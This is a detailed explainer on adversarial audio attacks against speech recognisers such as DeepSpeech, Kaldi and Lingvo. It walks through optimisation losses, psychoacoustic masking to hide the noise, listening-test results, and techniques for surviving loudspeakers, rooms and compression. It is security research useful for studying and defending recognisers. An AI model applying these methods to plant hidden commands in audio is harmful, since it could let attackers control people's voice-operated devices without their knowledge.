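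Step 2 has to calculate the slope through the entire recogniser. The software first works out how the loss depends on the letter probabilities, then how those depend on the MFCC features, and finally how the features depend on the samples. Multiplying these slopes together gives each sample's effect on the loss, added up over all the letters it influences. The 2016 attack on Sphinx instead started from fixed target features and built a matching waveform one slice at a time. The DeepSpeech attack adjusts the whole recording at once, which is 80,000 samples for a five-second clip.

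Carlini and Wagner make the adjustments with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that sets the step size separately for each number. In their image experiments, Adam produced results as good as those of two simpler methods, and did so much faster. They set it to change a sample by roughly 10 units per iteration, on a scale that runs to 32,767. Many small steps are necessary because a single large step in the initial downhill direction does not produce a targeted adversarial example.

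The choice of c also affects the result. When Carlini and Wagner varied it in an attack on a network that reads handwritten digits, values below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but altered the image more than necessary. With a large c, the first steps reduce the loss as fast as possible, however much noise that adds. The best choice was usually the smallest value that still succeeded. These values do not apply to audio, where the two terms have a different scale.

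The search works with fractions, but an audio file stores whole numbers, and rounding 80,000 samples can undo a result that is sensitive to small changes. According to the slides by Carlini and Wagner, they solved this by adding a little random noise during the search, so that the search could not end on a solution that depends on the exact fractions.

### A thousand attempts

Carlini and Wagner used the first 100 test clips from Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of voice recordings. For each clip, they picked ten incorrect transcriptions at random, leaving out any that could not fit into the clip. All 1,000 attempts produced exactly the target phrase, so the true failure rate on similar material is probably below about 0.3%, though this bound is less firm than it would be with 1,000 separate clips.

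The mean distortion was −31 dB, or about 2.8% of the recording's peak amplitude. Carlini and Wagner compare this to the difference between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room. But the 95% interval ran from −15 to −45 dB, or from 18% to 0.6% of the peak, a roughly 30-fold range.

The 100% success rate means that the attack always found a perturbation that worked, but only the distortion figures show how quiet it was. The search begins with a generous cap on the perturbation's loudness, and an attempt counts as a success however loud the result is. If an attacker had to stay at or below −30 dB, for example, many of the 1,000 examples would have been useless.

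Each extra character in the target sentence requires noise about 0.1 dB louder, so ten more characters raise the noise's peak by about 12%. A longer original recording makes any given target easier to produce. The two effects seemed to roughly cancel out, but Carlini and Wagner could not establish this with statistical confidence.

One adversarial example took about an hour to compute on a single NVIDIA 1080 Ti, a gaming graphics card. Computing ten at once reduced this to a few minutes each, although each then needed some individual fine-tuning. At an hour each, the whole test would have taken about six weeks on one card. An attacker who needs only one recording can make it in about an hour, in advance of the attack.

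### A second stage for quieter noise

The first stage adds more noise than necessary because the CTC loss can keep falling after a letter is correct. Suppose the target is "ABCD" and DeepSpeech already writes "ABCX". Only the last letter needs to change, but making the A clearer also lowers the CTC loss, so the attack uses some of its noise on letters that are already right. The CTC loss is based on negative log probability, which had been the worst of seven losses in the experiments on images. The choice of loss in those experiments changed the distortion by a factor of three.

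Carlini and Wagner therefore add a second stage, in which the loss for each slice drops to zero once the intended symbol is the most probable one. Computing this loss requires an alignment, which specifies the intended symbol for each slice. There are far too many alignments to try them all, so the second stage takes the most probable symbol in each slice of the first stage's result and keeps that alignment fixed.

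For each slice, the new loss compares the wanted symbol with its strongest rival:

margin loss = max(score of the strongest other symbol − score of the wanted symbol, 0)

The loss is the amount by which the wanted symbol's score falls below the highest score among the other symbols. It is zero once the wanted symbol scores highest, so raising that symbol's score further doesn't reduce the loss.

The paper prints this formula with the two scores reversed. As printed, the loss would be zero for a wrong letter and positive for a right one, so minimising it would leave the wrong letters unchanged and weaken the ones that were already correct. That contradicts the paper's explanation, and the 2016 paper on images has the scores in the order given here. The reversed formula also appears in Carlini and Wagner's IEEE workshop version. It is almost certainly a misprint, but it will affect anyone who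 programs the attack from the paper alone.

The toy recogniser with three slices and the symbols a, b and blank shows the difference. Suppose the first stage has made it write "ba", with the probabilities in the middle columns below. The fixed alignment is b, blank, a.

| Slice | Wanted symbol | After stage one: a / b / blank | After stage two: a / b / blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | 0.10 / 0.60 / 0.30 | 0.34 / 0.36 / 0.30 |
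| 2 | blank | 0.30 / 0.20 / 0.50 | 0.33 / 0.31 / 0.36 |
| 3 | a | 0.70 / 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.34 / 0.30 |

After stage one, the wanted symbol leads by at least 0.2 in every slice, so the margin loss is already zero. Only |δ|² is left to minimise, and the attack can shrink the noise until each lead is almost gone, as in the last column. Minimising the CTC loss would have worked against this, because that loss rises from 0.70 to 1.62 as the noise shrinks.

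The second stage also gives each slice its own weight in place of the single constant c. Some letters are harder to produce than others, and a single constant has to be large enough for the hardest one, which makes it too large for all the rest. With separate weights, the attack can push hard on one stubborn slice and gently on its neighbours:

minimise |δ|² + Σ cᵢ · (margin loss in slice i), subject to distortion of δ < τ

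The paper writes the margin in terms of probabilities but later calls the loss "logit-based", meaning that it uses the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. In earlier attacks on images of handwritten digits, the margin between raw scores produced an adversarial example every time, while the margin between probabilities succeeded in 18% to 83% of cases, depending on the target and the method.

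The second stage lowered the mean distortion on the same 100 clips from −31 to −38 dB, so the perturbation's peak fell from 2.8% to 1.3% of the recording's peak.

However, these quieter examples are only guaranteed to work against greedy decoding. In the toy example, greedy decoding outputs "ba" from the probabilities in the last column. But the total probability of "ba" over all its alignments is 0.199, compared with 0.207 for "b" and 0.215 for "a", so a beam search that adds up the alignments correctly would output "a". Carlini and Wagner found a similar problem with the real system, where beam search often gave a text closer to the target than to the original, but not the exact target.

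Later versions of DeepSpeech always used beam search, so −31 dB is more relevant than −38 dB for an attack on the complete recogniser.

### Very fast speech, music and silence

DeepSpeech can output up to 50 characters a second, but people speak at perhaps 15. Carlini and Wagner reached the maximum, so a short clip can produce a long text. The margin loss is easy to apply at this rate because only one alignment is possible, with one character in every slice. (Double letters would not fit, because they need a blank between them.) The mean distortion rose to −18 dB.

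The original recording does not have to contain speech. Carlini and Wagner took five-second clips of classical music and made DeepSpeech transcribe them as sentences from Common Voice. The project page has a few seconds of a Bach cello suite that DeepSpeech transcribes as "speech can be embedded in music". The method is the same as for speech, but the search needed 20,000 iterations and the mean distortion was −20 dB. Carlini and Wagner call this "slightly larger" than for speech, but the perturbation's peak is about three and a half times as high as at −31 dB. The result showed that a hidden command can sound like music, and that white-box attacks work on recurrent networks, at least when the attacker can deliver the file directly. Work on hidden commands had left both questions open in 2016.

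An attacker can also make DeepSpeech transcribe speech as an empty text. The attack succeeds if either the blank or the space scores highest in each slice, since a row of spaces contains no words. The loss compares the higher of these two scores with the highest score of any letter. The printed formula has the same reversed sign. An empty text was the easiest target, with a distortion below −45 dB.

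| Target | Mean distortion | Peak of δ relative to the recording's peak | The same ratio as power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any phrase, first stage | −31 dB | 2.8% | 0.08% |
| Any phrase, second stage, greedy decoding only | −38 dB | 1.3% | 0.02% |
| 50 characters a second | −18 dB | 12.6% | 1.6% |
| A phrase hidden in music | −20 dB | 10% | 1% |
| Silence | below −45 dB | under 0.6% | under 0.004% |

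A long recording is easier to attack than a short one, perhaps partly because speech is easy to silence. In a long recording, the attack can suppress the sounds it doesn't need until the remaining letters are close to the target, while in a short one it has to add new letters.

The last column of the table also suggests that the paper's best-known phrase, which describes the altered recording as "over 99.9% similar" to the original, refers to power. The abstract uses the phrase without defining similarity. The average perturbation has a peak amplitude 2.8% of the original's, which would make the two recordings about 97% similar. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, and 2.8% squared is 0.08%, which leaves 99.92%. Carlini and Wagner do not explain the phrase this way.

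On this reading, 99.9% corresponds to exactly −30 dB, close to the average result. Perhaps nearly half of the 1,000 examples were louder than that, and so were the music and the very fast speech. The figure also has little to do with hearing, since a sound with a thousandth of another's power can still be quite audible, particularly during a pause.

### What 100% success does not cover

All 1,000 attempts targeted the same network, which received the audio files unchanged. Adding faint random noise to a finished example destroyed the target transcription, even when the noise was too weak to affect ordinary recordings. MP3 compression did the same unless the attack had allowed for it. None of the examples worked after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that this limited the threat in practice. They did not determine whether an example made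 for one model would also fool another.

A fresh attack on a different model may also be less successful. *Beyond Lₚ clipping* (2021), which introduced another white-box attack, also ran Carlini and Wagner's method on a recogniser called Wav2Letter and found that its success rate fell short of 100%. The paper suggests that this may be because Wav2Letter has no recurrent layer, or because it has no MFCC step. If so, these components may have helped the attacker against DeepSpeech, even though they seem to make it more complicated to attack. The paper did not test this separately.

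Even a shift in time can break an adversarial example. In *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples*, Dörr, Markert and colleagues (2020) placed up to a twentieth of a second of silence in front of four adversarial recordings. The transcriptions then differed from the targets by up to 30 single-letter edits. The silence doesn't change the sound, but it moves the points where DeepSpeech cuts the recording into slices, and the attack had tuned the noise to the original points. A shift of 320 samples is exactly one slice, so it restores the original division. When Dörr and colleagues varied the amount of silence during the search, three of the four examples worked at every shift, and the fourth was never off by more than one letter.

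### Repeating the result

Carlini and Wagner released their code under an open licence, together with the 100 test clips and a way to check that one has the same copy of the model. Repeating the exact experiment is still awkward. The original attack ran on DeepSpeech 0.1.0, while the code most people downloaded in 2020 was a revision for version 0.4.1. In its instructions, Carlini and Wagner warn in capital letters that this is not the code used in the paper, and they point anyone who wants to reproduce the paper to an older copy. They add that large parts would need rewriting for version 0.5.1, which computed the sound features differently. An attack that has to differentiate through every step of a recogniser stops working when the developers replace one of those steps, even if the recogniser is no more secure than before.

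Later groups therefore mostly applied the method to a newer network instead of repeating the original experiment, and their results are close to the original ones. Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger (2022), in *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, ran the attack on DeepSpeech 0.4.1 for 1,000 iterations, with 40 attempts in each of four tests. All the attempts succeeded when the target was about as long as the original sentence, was half as long, or only added a word such as "not". When the target was 50% longer, one of the 40 attempts failed.

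Markert and colleagues also trained a German version of DeepSpeech, and attacks on it had the same success rates as attacks on the English version. In most of the tests, the attack succeeded sooner and with quieter noise on the German model. Markert and colleagues suggest this may be partly because spelling matches sound more closely in German. But the German model was trained on about 160 hours of speech and the English one on 1,000, so the difference may have little to do with language.

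Most of the 5,000 iterations in the original attack probably went into making the noise quieter, since success comes early. In *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (2020), a paper on defences, the attack ran for only 100 iterations on DeepSpeech 0.4.1 and still succeeded on 92% of 100 Common Voice clips and 94.5% of 200 LibriSpeech clips. *SirenAttack* (2019), which compared the original attack with a competing one, reports that the original reached 100% success on Common Voice recordings at iteration 94. The choice of clips and targets may explain the difference in success rates.

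In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) applied the attack to recordings of 109 English speakers, with 16 targets ranging from "yes" to tongue-twisters of more than 100 characters. Their tables include all 109 speakers for the shorter targets but only 47 for one sentence of 123 characters. The paper doesn't explain why, but some attempts may have failed, or some recordings may have been too short, since that sentence needs at least two and a half seconds of audio.

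One study focused mainly on a side effect of the added noise, which was meant to change only the transcription but also made the speakers harder to recognise. With "yes" as the target, two speaker-recognition systems, set to accept one impostor in 1,000, still matched every altered recording to the right person. With a long sentence about a wizard and boxes of quartz, one system matched 44% of the recordings and the other 72%. Two of the longest targets also needed some of the loudest noise, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 15 dB, so it is hard to tell whether the length of the sentence or the strength of the noise caused the drop. A long hidden command could therefore fool the speech recogniser and still fail on a device that checks the owner's voice.

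## Can people hear the altered sound?

People can usually hear the noise if the attacker has only made it quiet. Attacks designed around human hearing are much harder to notice. They often add more noise, but they put it where the ear is least likely to pick it up. In the test most favourable to these attacks, people who heard a single clip called the altered recordings noisy only slightly more often than the untouched ones. Many still noticed a difference when they could compare a clip with the original.

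### What a decibel figure leaves out

Carlini and Wagner's average distortion of −31 dB is a ratio of two peaks, and it treats all frequencies alike. The ear doesn't. A common approximation, with the frequency f in kilohertz, gives the quietest tone that a person can hear in silence:

threshold in silence = 3.64 · f^(−0.8) − 6.5 · e^(−0.6 · (f − 3.3)²) + 0.001 · f⁴

A 100-hertz tone becomes audible at 23 dB and a 3,300-hertz tone at −5 dB, so the lower tone needs about 25 times the amplitude to be heard.

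Added noise is also easiest to hear in silence. A loud tone hides quieter sounds close to it in frequency, an effect called masking. MP3 compression calculates which parts of a recording are masked so that it can discard them, and an attacker can use the same calculation to find where added noise will go unnoticed.

### Computing a masking threshold

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, compute the threshold in four steps:

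1. They cut the recording into overlapping slices of 2,048 samples and measure the level of each frequency within a slice.
2. They look for maskers, which are frequencies that stand out from their neighbours, exceed the threshold in silence and are the strongest within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the hearing range into 24 bands and, like the mel scale, follows the ear's own resolution.
3. They work out what each masker hides. For a masker with a level of L dB (above 40) at position b on the Bark scale, the threshold at its own frequency is L − 6.025 − 0.275b. It falls by 27 dB per Bark towards lower frequencies and by 27 − 0.37 · (L − 40) dB per Bark towards higher ones.
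4. They convert all these thresholds and the threshold in silence from decibels to energies, add them up and convert the sum back.

Suppose a slice contains a single tone of 80 dB at 1,000 hertz, which is 8.5 on the Bark scale. The threshold at that frequency is about 71.6 dB, and it falls by 12.2 dB per Bark towards higher frequencies. An attacker considers two perturbations, both pure tones:

| Frequency of the perturbation | Distance from the masker | Masking threshold | Level of the perturbation | Result |
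|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 Hz | 1.2 Bark | 57 dB | 50 dB | 7 dB below, inaudible |
| 3,000 Hz | 7.1 Bark | −4 dB | 10 dB | 14 dB above, audible |

At 3,000 hertz the masker has almost no effect, so the hearing threshold is close to its level in silence. The inaudible perturbation has 100 times the amplitude of the audible one. Its distortion on Carlini and Wagner's scale is −30 dB, compared with −70 dB for the audible one, so their measure ranks the two in the wrong order of audibility.

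Masking is also weaker below the masker's frequency than above it. At 800 hertz, which is about as far below the masker as 1,200 hertz is above it, the threshold is only 35 dB.

The calculation needs an assumption about playback volume, because an audio file doesn't specify it. Qin and colleagues set the loudest component at 96 dB, which is very loud for speech. This raises the tone in the example from 80 to 96 dB and the second perturbation from 10 to 26 dB. But the threshold at 3,000 hertz rises from −4 to 43 dB, so the same perturbation now counts as inaudible. Someone who plays the file at a lower volume may therefore hear noise that the formula treats as hidden. Qin and colleagues also treat every masker as a pure tone, which works against the attacker because noise-like sounds hide more.

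### Hearing thresholds in an attack on Kaldi

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues built the thresholds used in MP3 compression into a white-box attack on Kaldi, an open-source recogniser. Kaldi's neural network only estimates which speech sound each slice of audio contains, and an older statistical model turns these estimates into words. The attacker therefore picks a target sound for every slice and minimises the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far the network's estimates are from the targets.

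The hearing thresholds are not part of this loss. They determine how far the attack may change each frequency in each slice:

room left = hearing threshold − level of the change so far + λ

The attack multiplies each step by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on how much more noise is allowed. Where no more is allowed, the factor is zero and the attack stops adding noise. A second, fixed factor makes the steps larger where the threshold is high. The constant λ is a tolerance in decibels, so a λ of 20 lets the noise exceed the threshold by up to 20 dB.

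The thresholds made the attack quieter but much less reliable. Without them, the WER against the attacker's sentence was 1.4%, and the noise exceeded the thresholds by an average of 11.6 dB. With the thresholds and a λ of 20, the excess fell to 7.0 dB but the WER rose to 64%. Schönherr and colleagues lowered the WER to 36% and the excess to 5.5 dB by timing the target sounds to fit the original recording as well as possible.

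The abstract reports success "in up to 98% of cases", which matches a test of 100 random pairs of speech recordings and target sentences. That test allowed up to 5,000 iterations and set λ to 40, a very generous tolerance. With no tolerance (λ = 0), at least 91 of 100 attempts still succeeded, but the noise was not fully hidden. In a separate test on speech, also with λ = 0, the noise exceeded the thresholds by 3 dB or more on average, partly because a change at one frequency also affects neighbouring frequencies.

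The researchers ran two listening tests, both with headphones in a soundproofed chamber. In the first, 22 people transcribed original and altered recordings. Their word error rate was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered versions, and nobody made out the hidden sentence. They recognised no speech even when they heard the perturbation alone. This test did not measure whether people noticed the noise.

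In a second test, thirty people, three of whom the researchers later excluded, rated the sound quality of several versions of nine clips from 0 to 100, with the original available for comparison. Versions made with hearing thresholds scored significantly higher than those made without. The originals usually scored higher still, and the altered versions often came close only for one clip of birdsong. Schönherr and colleagues point out that a victim would not normally have the original to compare.

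Masking also works over time. Schönherr explains in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *IT Security* (2019) that while the ear is processing a sound at one frequency, people miss quiet sounds for a few milliseconds. Qin and colleagues' formulas cover only sounds that occur at the same time.

### First a working perturbation, then a hidden one

Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a fully neural recogniser that has no CTC step. Their loss has two terms:

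loss = cross-entropy of the target phrase + α · masking loss

masking loss = average over all frequencies of max(level of δ − masking threshold, 0)

Noise below the threshold adds nothing to the sum, however strong it is. In the example above, the 50 dB tone would add 0 and the 10 dB tone would add 14.

Qin and colleagues split the search into two stages, because a large perturbation is hard to push below the threshold while it also has to fool the network. The first stage ignores masking and looks for a small perturbation that fools the network, gradually lowering a cap on its size as in the attack on DeepSpeech. The second stage removes the cap and adds the masking loss. The attack raises α while the network outputs the target phrase and lowers it if the network repeatedly fails to do so. The noise can then grow stronger where the recording masks it and shrink elsewhere.

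Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 altered LibriSpeech recordings as the attacker's target sentences, which were about as long as the originals. It transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake.

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, asked them to wear headphones and excluded three who failed simple control questions. Each worker answered one of three questions about 20 clips or pairs of clips. For comparison, the study also included Carlini and Wagner's attack, recomputed for the same target phrases.

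The first question, whether a single clip contained any background noise, comes closest to the conditions of a real attack. Workers heard noise in 19% of the originals, 23% of the masked examples and 66% of the plain ones. The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant, though this doesn't prove that the originals and masked examples sound equally clean.

Listeners were better at noticing the change when they could compare two clips. When asked which sounded more natural, they chose the original over the masked version 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. That result is consistent with hearing a real difference in about a third of the pairs and guessing in the rest. The word "imperceptible" in the paper's title is therefore fair for a clip heard alone but too strong for a direct comparison.

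### The perceptual attack on DeepSpeech

Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, applied masking to DeepSpeech. They trained their own version of the network on LibriSpeech instead of using Mozilla's release, and they used greedy decoding. Their loss is a weighted mixture:

α · CTC loss of the target + (1 − α) · perceptual loss

The perceptual loss multiplies the noise energy at each frequency by 10^(−0.06 · masking threshold in dB) and adds up the results. With the thresholds from the example, the penalty for a given amount of energy is nearly 5,000 times as large at 3,000 hertz as at 1,200. Unlike the masking loss of Qin and colleagues, this penalty never drops to zero. The inaudible 50 dB tone would incur about twice the penalty of the audible 10 dB tone because it has 10,000 times the energy. The loss's practical advantage is that the weights need computing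 only once and the search can then work directly on the samples, which avoids the numerical instability of earlier methods.

Szurley and Kolter compared the perceptual attack with a plain one on 100 recordings, using one three-word target. Both succeeded every time. The perceptual attack added 2.4 times as much noise energy, with an SNR of 24.1 dB compared with 27.9 dB for the plain attack, but its estimated sound quality was higher, at 4.0 compared with 3.3 on a scale from 0.5 to 4.5. Giving the perceptual loss still more weight brought the score close to the maximum, but the transcriptions began to fail at an α of 0.3.

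These figures are on a different scale from Carlini and Wagner's −31 dB, and the plain attack here limited the total energy of the noise instead of its peak. Within the experiment, though, the noisier recordings got the better quality score.

The score comes from PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), a program designed to assess telephone networks and audio compression. No listeners took part, so the paper's description of the attacks as "virtually imperceptible to listeners" is a prediction. The paper presents the absence of listeners as an advantage because it avoids the trouble of running listening tests.

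### How the listening tests compare

Predictions of what people will hear need to be checked against listeners' judgements. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) had at least five volunteers rate each of 18,000 pairs of original and altered music clips and compared the ratings with existing quality formulas. It concluded that attacks on music need a measure closer to human judgement. Papers on defences often use simpler formulas. *WaveGuard* (2021), for instance, measures the noise by its largest sample value and its relative loudness in decibels. *Dompteur* (2021), which presents a defence meant to force the noise into the audible range, included a listening test because it considered its noise ratio only a rough guide to what people hear.

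Even careful listening tests can disagree. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) asked 25 people nearly the same questions that Qin and colleagues had asked. Ettenhofer's team attacked a recogniser from the SpeechBrain toolkit and used a more detailed masking model, which treats tones and noise-like sounds separately.

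| Answer | Study | Original | Plain attack | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This clip is clean" | Qin and colleagues | 81% | 34% | 77% |
| | Ettenhofer and colleagues | 82% | 14% | 36% |
| "These two clips are identical" (each compared with the original) | Qin and colleagues | 85% | 24% | 76% |
| | Ettenhofer and colleagues | 90% | 0% | 44% |
| Picked the original from a pair | Qin and colleagues | – | 82% | 66% |
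| | Ettenhofer and colleagues | – | 80% | 80% |

Masking helped in both studies, but in the second one most listeners still noticed something. The wording of the instructions may have contributed, since Qin and colleagues asked about background noise, while Ettenhofer and colleagues told people to listen for "unusual noise, artifacts, manipulations". Their participants were colleagues and friends, mostly under 30, and about two thirds used headphones. The online player also displayed a small picture of the waveform, which may have revealed some alterations. The masked examples had an average SNR of 7 dB, compared with 23 dB for the plain ones, which means about 37 times the noise energy. Listeners still ranked the masked version best of the four attacks in sound quality.

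Whether listeners hear noise in a clip also depends on the other clips in the test. Qin and colleagues repeated their questions with adversarial examples built to work in simulated rooms, which requires much louder noise. Listeners heard noise in only 6% of the original clips, down from 19% in the earlier test, probably because they could compare them with obviously noisy ones. They heard noise in 83% of the altered clips, even with masking.

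Some tests measured only whether people could make out the hidden words. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), 25 people per example had to pick the hidden phrase from a list of eight. For five of the six examples, only one or two people picked correctly, fewer than the three or so expected from guessing. The paper concludes that its examples "sound like mere noise" and are almost unnoticeable, but people can notice a noise without hearing any words in it.

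### Audible but natural

An attacker can also make a change that people can hear but that sounds normal. Some later attacks disguise the change as reverberation. *SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) alters the prosody of a sentence, meaning its melody, rhythm and emphasis. A generative model speaks the original words in the original voice with a different intonation, and a search program varies that intonation until the recogniser transcribes the speech as the target phrase. The attack adds no noise, and someone who has never heard the original has no reason to find the intonation suspicious.

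The method succeeded in 84.9% of attempts across five recognisers, without access to their internals. Changing intonation gives the attacker less freedom than adding noise, because speech sounds odd if its intonation changes too much. Target phrases that sounded like the original sentence were the easiest, and an automatic quality score tended to fall as the target phrases got longer.

Yu and colleagues had 168 people transcribe short clips and rate their naturalness from 1 to 5, without telling them the purpose of the study. The originals scored 3.77, the SMACK examples 3.58 and examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method 1.89. The participants' transcripts had a word error rate of 2.2% for the originals, 4.7% for SMACK and 18.8% for Carlini and Wagner's method.

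The last figure suggests that the comparison was unusually unfavorable to the older attack. In the study by Ettenhofer and colleagues, listeners transcribed the speech correctly in every version, including the plain attack. Yu and colleagues used only four clips of each kind, and their four noisy ones may have been particularly loud. It is more informative that SMACK scored close to the originals, but that score measures only naturalness. Yu and colleagues didn't ask their listeners whether the altered sentence sounded the same as the original, and it wasn't meant to.

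## Do the attacks survive loudspeakers, rooms and microphones?

Some do, but they need much louder noise than attacks that feed an audio file directly to the recogniser. Carlini and Wagner's 2018 adversarial examples for DeepSpeech failed when played through a loudspeaker, and even when faint random noise was added. Other researchers soon used real loudspeakers to make DeepSpeech and similar recognisers transcribe chosen phrases, usually a few words at a time and from no more than a few metres away.

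### Allowing for noise and compression

Random noise breaks an ordinary example so easily because the target phrase only just beats its rivals.

Carlini and Wagner fixed this with a technique from research on images, called expectation over transformation. Its best-known product is a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier took for a rifle from almost every angle. The attack lowers the average loss over many randomly altered copies of the recording, not the loss for one exact file:

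minimise the average, over random changes t, of loss(t(x + δ), target phrase)

Here, t adds random noise. The attack can't compute the full average, so at each step it adds fresh noise to the recording, computes the gradient of the loss and adjusts δ slightly. Suppose one perturbation has a loss of 1 without noise and an average loss of 40 with it, while another has a loss of 5 without noise and an average of 8 with it. A search that ignores noise would choose the first, but minimizing the average loss leads to the second, which is slightly worse on the clean file but far more likely to work when noise is added.

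Carlini and Wagner started from an example in which the target phrase already scored well above the alternatives, and made it robust to noise at −30 dB. This raised the distortion by about 10 dB, roughly tripling its amplitude. For an average example at −31 dB, the same increase would raise the perturbation's peak from 2.8% to 9% of the recording's peak.

Making an attack survive MP3 compression requires a different method because the compression rounds numbers. A tiny change to a sample usually makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient is zero and can't guide the search. Carlini and Wagner ran the real compression to get the loss, but calculated the gradient as if compression left the recording unchanged.

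A small example shows why this can work. A program rounds x to the nearest whole number, and an attacker who starts at x = 2.4 wants the result to be 5. The loss is the squared difference between the result and 5. Its true slope is zero, because x still rounds to 2 after a tiny change. If the attacker instead assumes that the result changes by the same amount as x, the slope is 2 · (2 − 5) = −6, and a step of a tenth of that size raises x to 3.0. The next steps take x through 3.4, 3.8, 4.0, 4.2 and 4.4 to 4.6, which rounds to 5. Single steps may be wrong in a real attack, but the errors tend to average out. To survive MP3 compression, the added noise had to be about 15 dB louder, or between five and six times the amplitude. The paper doesn't give success rates for either repair.

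### What a room does to a perturbation

A microphone picks up the direct sound from the loudspeaker, followed by echoes from the walls, the floor and the furniture. The room's impulse response, h, describes all of these together. It is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker emitted a single click. Any other sound is a long row of clicks of different heights, and each of them brings its own echoes:

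received(n) = h(0) · s(n) + h(1) · s(n − 1) + h(2) · s(n − 2) + …

Here s is the sound that the loudspeaker plays and n numbers the samples. This operation is called convolution. Suppose the direct sound arrives at full strength and there is only one echo, half as strong and one sample late:

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ as computed | 10 | −6 | 4 | −8 | 2 | 0 |
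| Echo | 0 | 5 | −3 | 2 | −4 | 1 |
| δ as received | 10 | −1 | 1 | −6 | −2 | 1 |

Every sample after the first has changed, and the fifth now pushes in the wrong direction. A real room produces thousands of echoes, and one that travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound arrives about 160 samples late.

The loudspeaker and the microphone also strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. This too is a convolution, so the attacker can include it in h. But Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey, *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, that both devices also add noise. Sound also gets weaker with distance, other noises mix in, and many recognisers clean up the recording before they transcribe it.

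Ordinary speech remains mostly recognisable despite the same echoes. When Qin and colleagues simulated rooms for the recogniser Lingvo, its word error rate on unaltered speech rose from 4.5% to 15.4%. In these simulations, adversarial examples made without allowing for the room failed every time, including those hidden by masking.

Convolution is easy to differentiate because the effect of source sample m on received sample n is h(n − m). The attacker can therefore place a simulated room in front of the recogniser as an extra layer, draw a new room every few steps and use the same averaging as for noise.

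### Songs through a real loudspeaker

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) attacked Kaldi with commands hidden in songs. They allowed for noise but not for echoes. At first they measured their equipment's noise by playing songs in a quiet room, recording them and subtracting the originals. An attack built on those measurements might only work on the same devices, so they used random noise instead.

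The songs worked for all 12 commands when given to Kaldi as files. Yuan and colleagues then played the songs for two of the commands through three loudspeakers, 1.5 metres from an iPhone that recorded them for Kaldi. The success rates ranged from 60% to 96%, depending mostly on the loudspeaker. These rates appear to be percentages of words recognised correctly, since the paper defines success that way for the files. One command had 12 words, most of them digits of a phone number. If errors were independent, a 96% rate would mean getting the whole command right about 61% of the time. At 60%, the phone would almost never dial the right number. However, an attacker can repeat a short command several times within a song and needs only one success.

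The first physical attack on DeepSpeech came from Yakura and Sakuma in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*. They don't say whose implementation they used, but their formulas include the MFCC step, which points to Mozilla's. They combined three measures:

1. They restricted the perturbation to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 hertz, which small loudspeakers and microphones handle well.
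2. They averaged over 615 impulse responses that other researchers had recorded in various rooms.
3. They added random noise during the search.

The researchers used two four-second clips, one from a Bach cello suite and one from a pop song, and three target phrases of two or three words each. They played the altered clips through a small loudspeaker to a microphone half a metre away, and in a second test broadcast them over FM radio. For all six combinations of clip and phrase, they found an example that DeepSpeech transcribed as the target phrase in all ten plays by loudspeaker and all ten by radio.

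The 100% success rate is less impressive given how Yakura and Sakuma found these examples. For each combination, they played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and reported the quietest version that never failed. If they used the same plays to choose the versions and to score them, luck may have raised the success rate. A version that works 80% of the time has about a 1 in 87 chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. An attacker who can't test versions in the target room also couldn't select them this way.

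They also tested which of the three measures mattered, with "hello world" as the target phrase. No single measure was enough. The frequency limit and the random noise were enough together, without impulse responses, but the SNR was about −4 dB, so the perturbation had more energy than the music. Adding the impulse responses raised the SNR to 9.3 dB for Bach and 11.8 dB for the pop song, which cut the perturbation's energy to less than a twentieth.

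### Rooms drawn at random

To attack without knowing the victim's room, Qin and colleagues simulated 1,000 rooms from a range of likely ones to search for perturbations, and another 100 to test them. They first searched for a quiet perturbation that worked in one random room, then allowed a slightly louder one that had to work in a set of random rooms at once. In the test rooms, Lingvo transcribed about 63% of the altered recordings as the target sentence, and 65% when the perturbation was allowed to be louder. The targets were full sentences, much longer than the phrases in the attacks with music. But no recordings were played through a loudspeaker, and Qin and colleagues state that their examples "do not play fully over-the-air".

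*Imperio* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2019) applied this approach to real rooms, again targeting Kaldi. The program simulates box-shaped rooms with random lengths between 2 and 15 metres, random loudspeaker and microphone positions, and a random reverberation time (the time an echo takes to fade by 60 dB). The search switches to a new simulated room every ten steps. Ten seconds of audio took up to 80 minutes to compute, and about four times as long with the longest simulated echoes.

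They made 20 examples for each test and played each five times, about three metres from the microphone. They counted an example as successful if Kaldi produced the exact target, apparently in at least one of the five plays.

| Reverberation time of the real room | Successes with short simulated echoes | Successes with long simulated echoes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 seconds | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 0.51 seconds | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
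| 0.65 seconds | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

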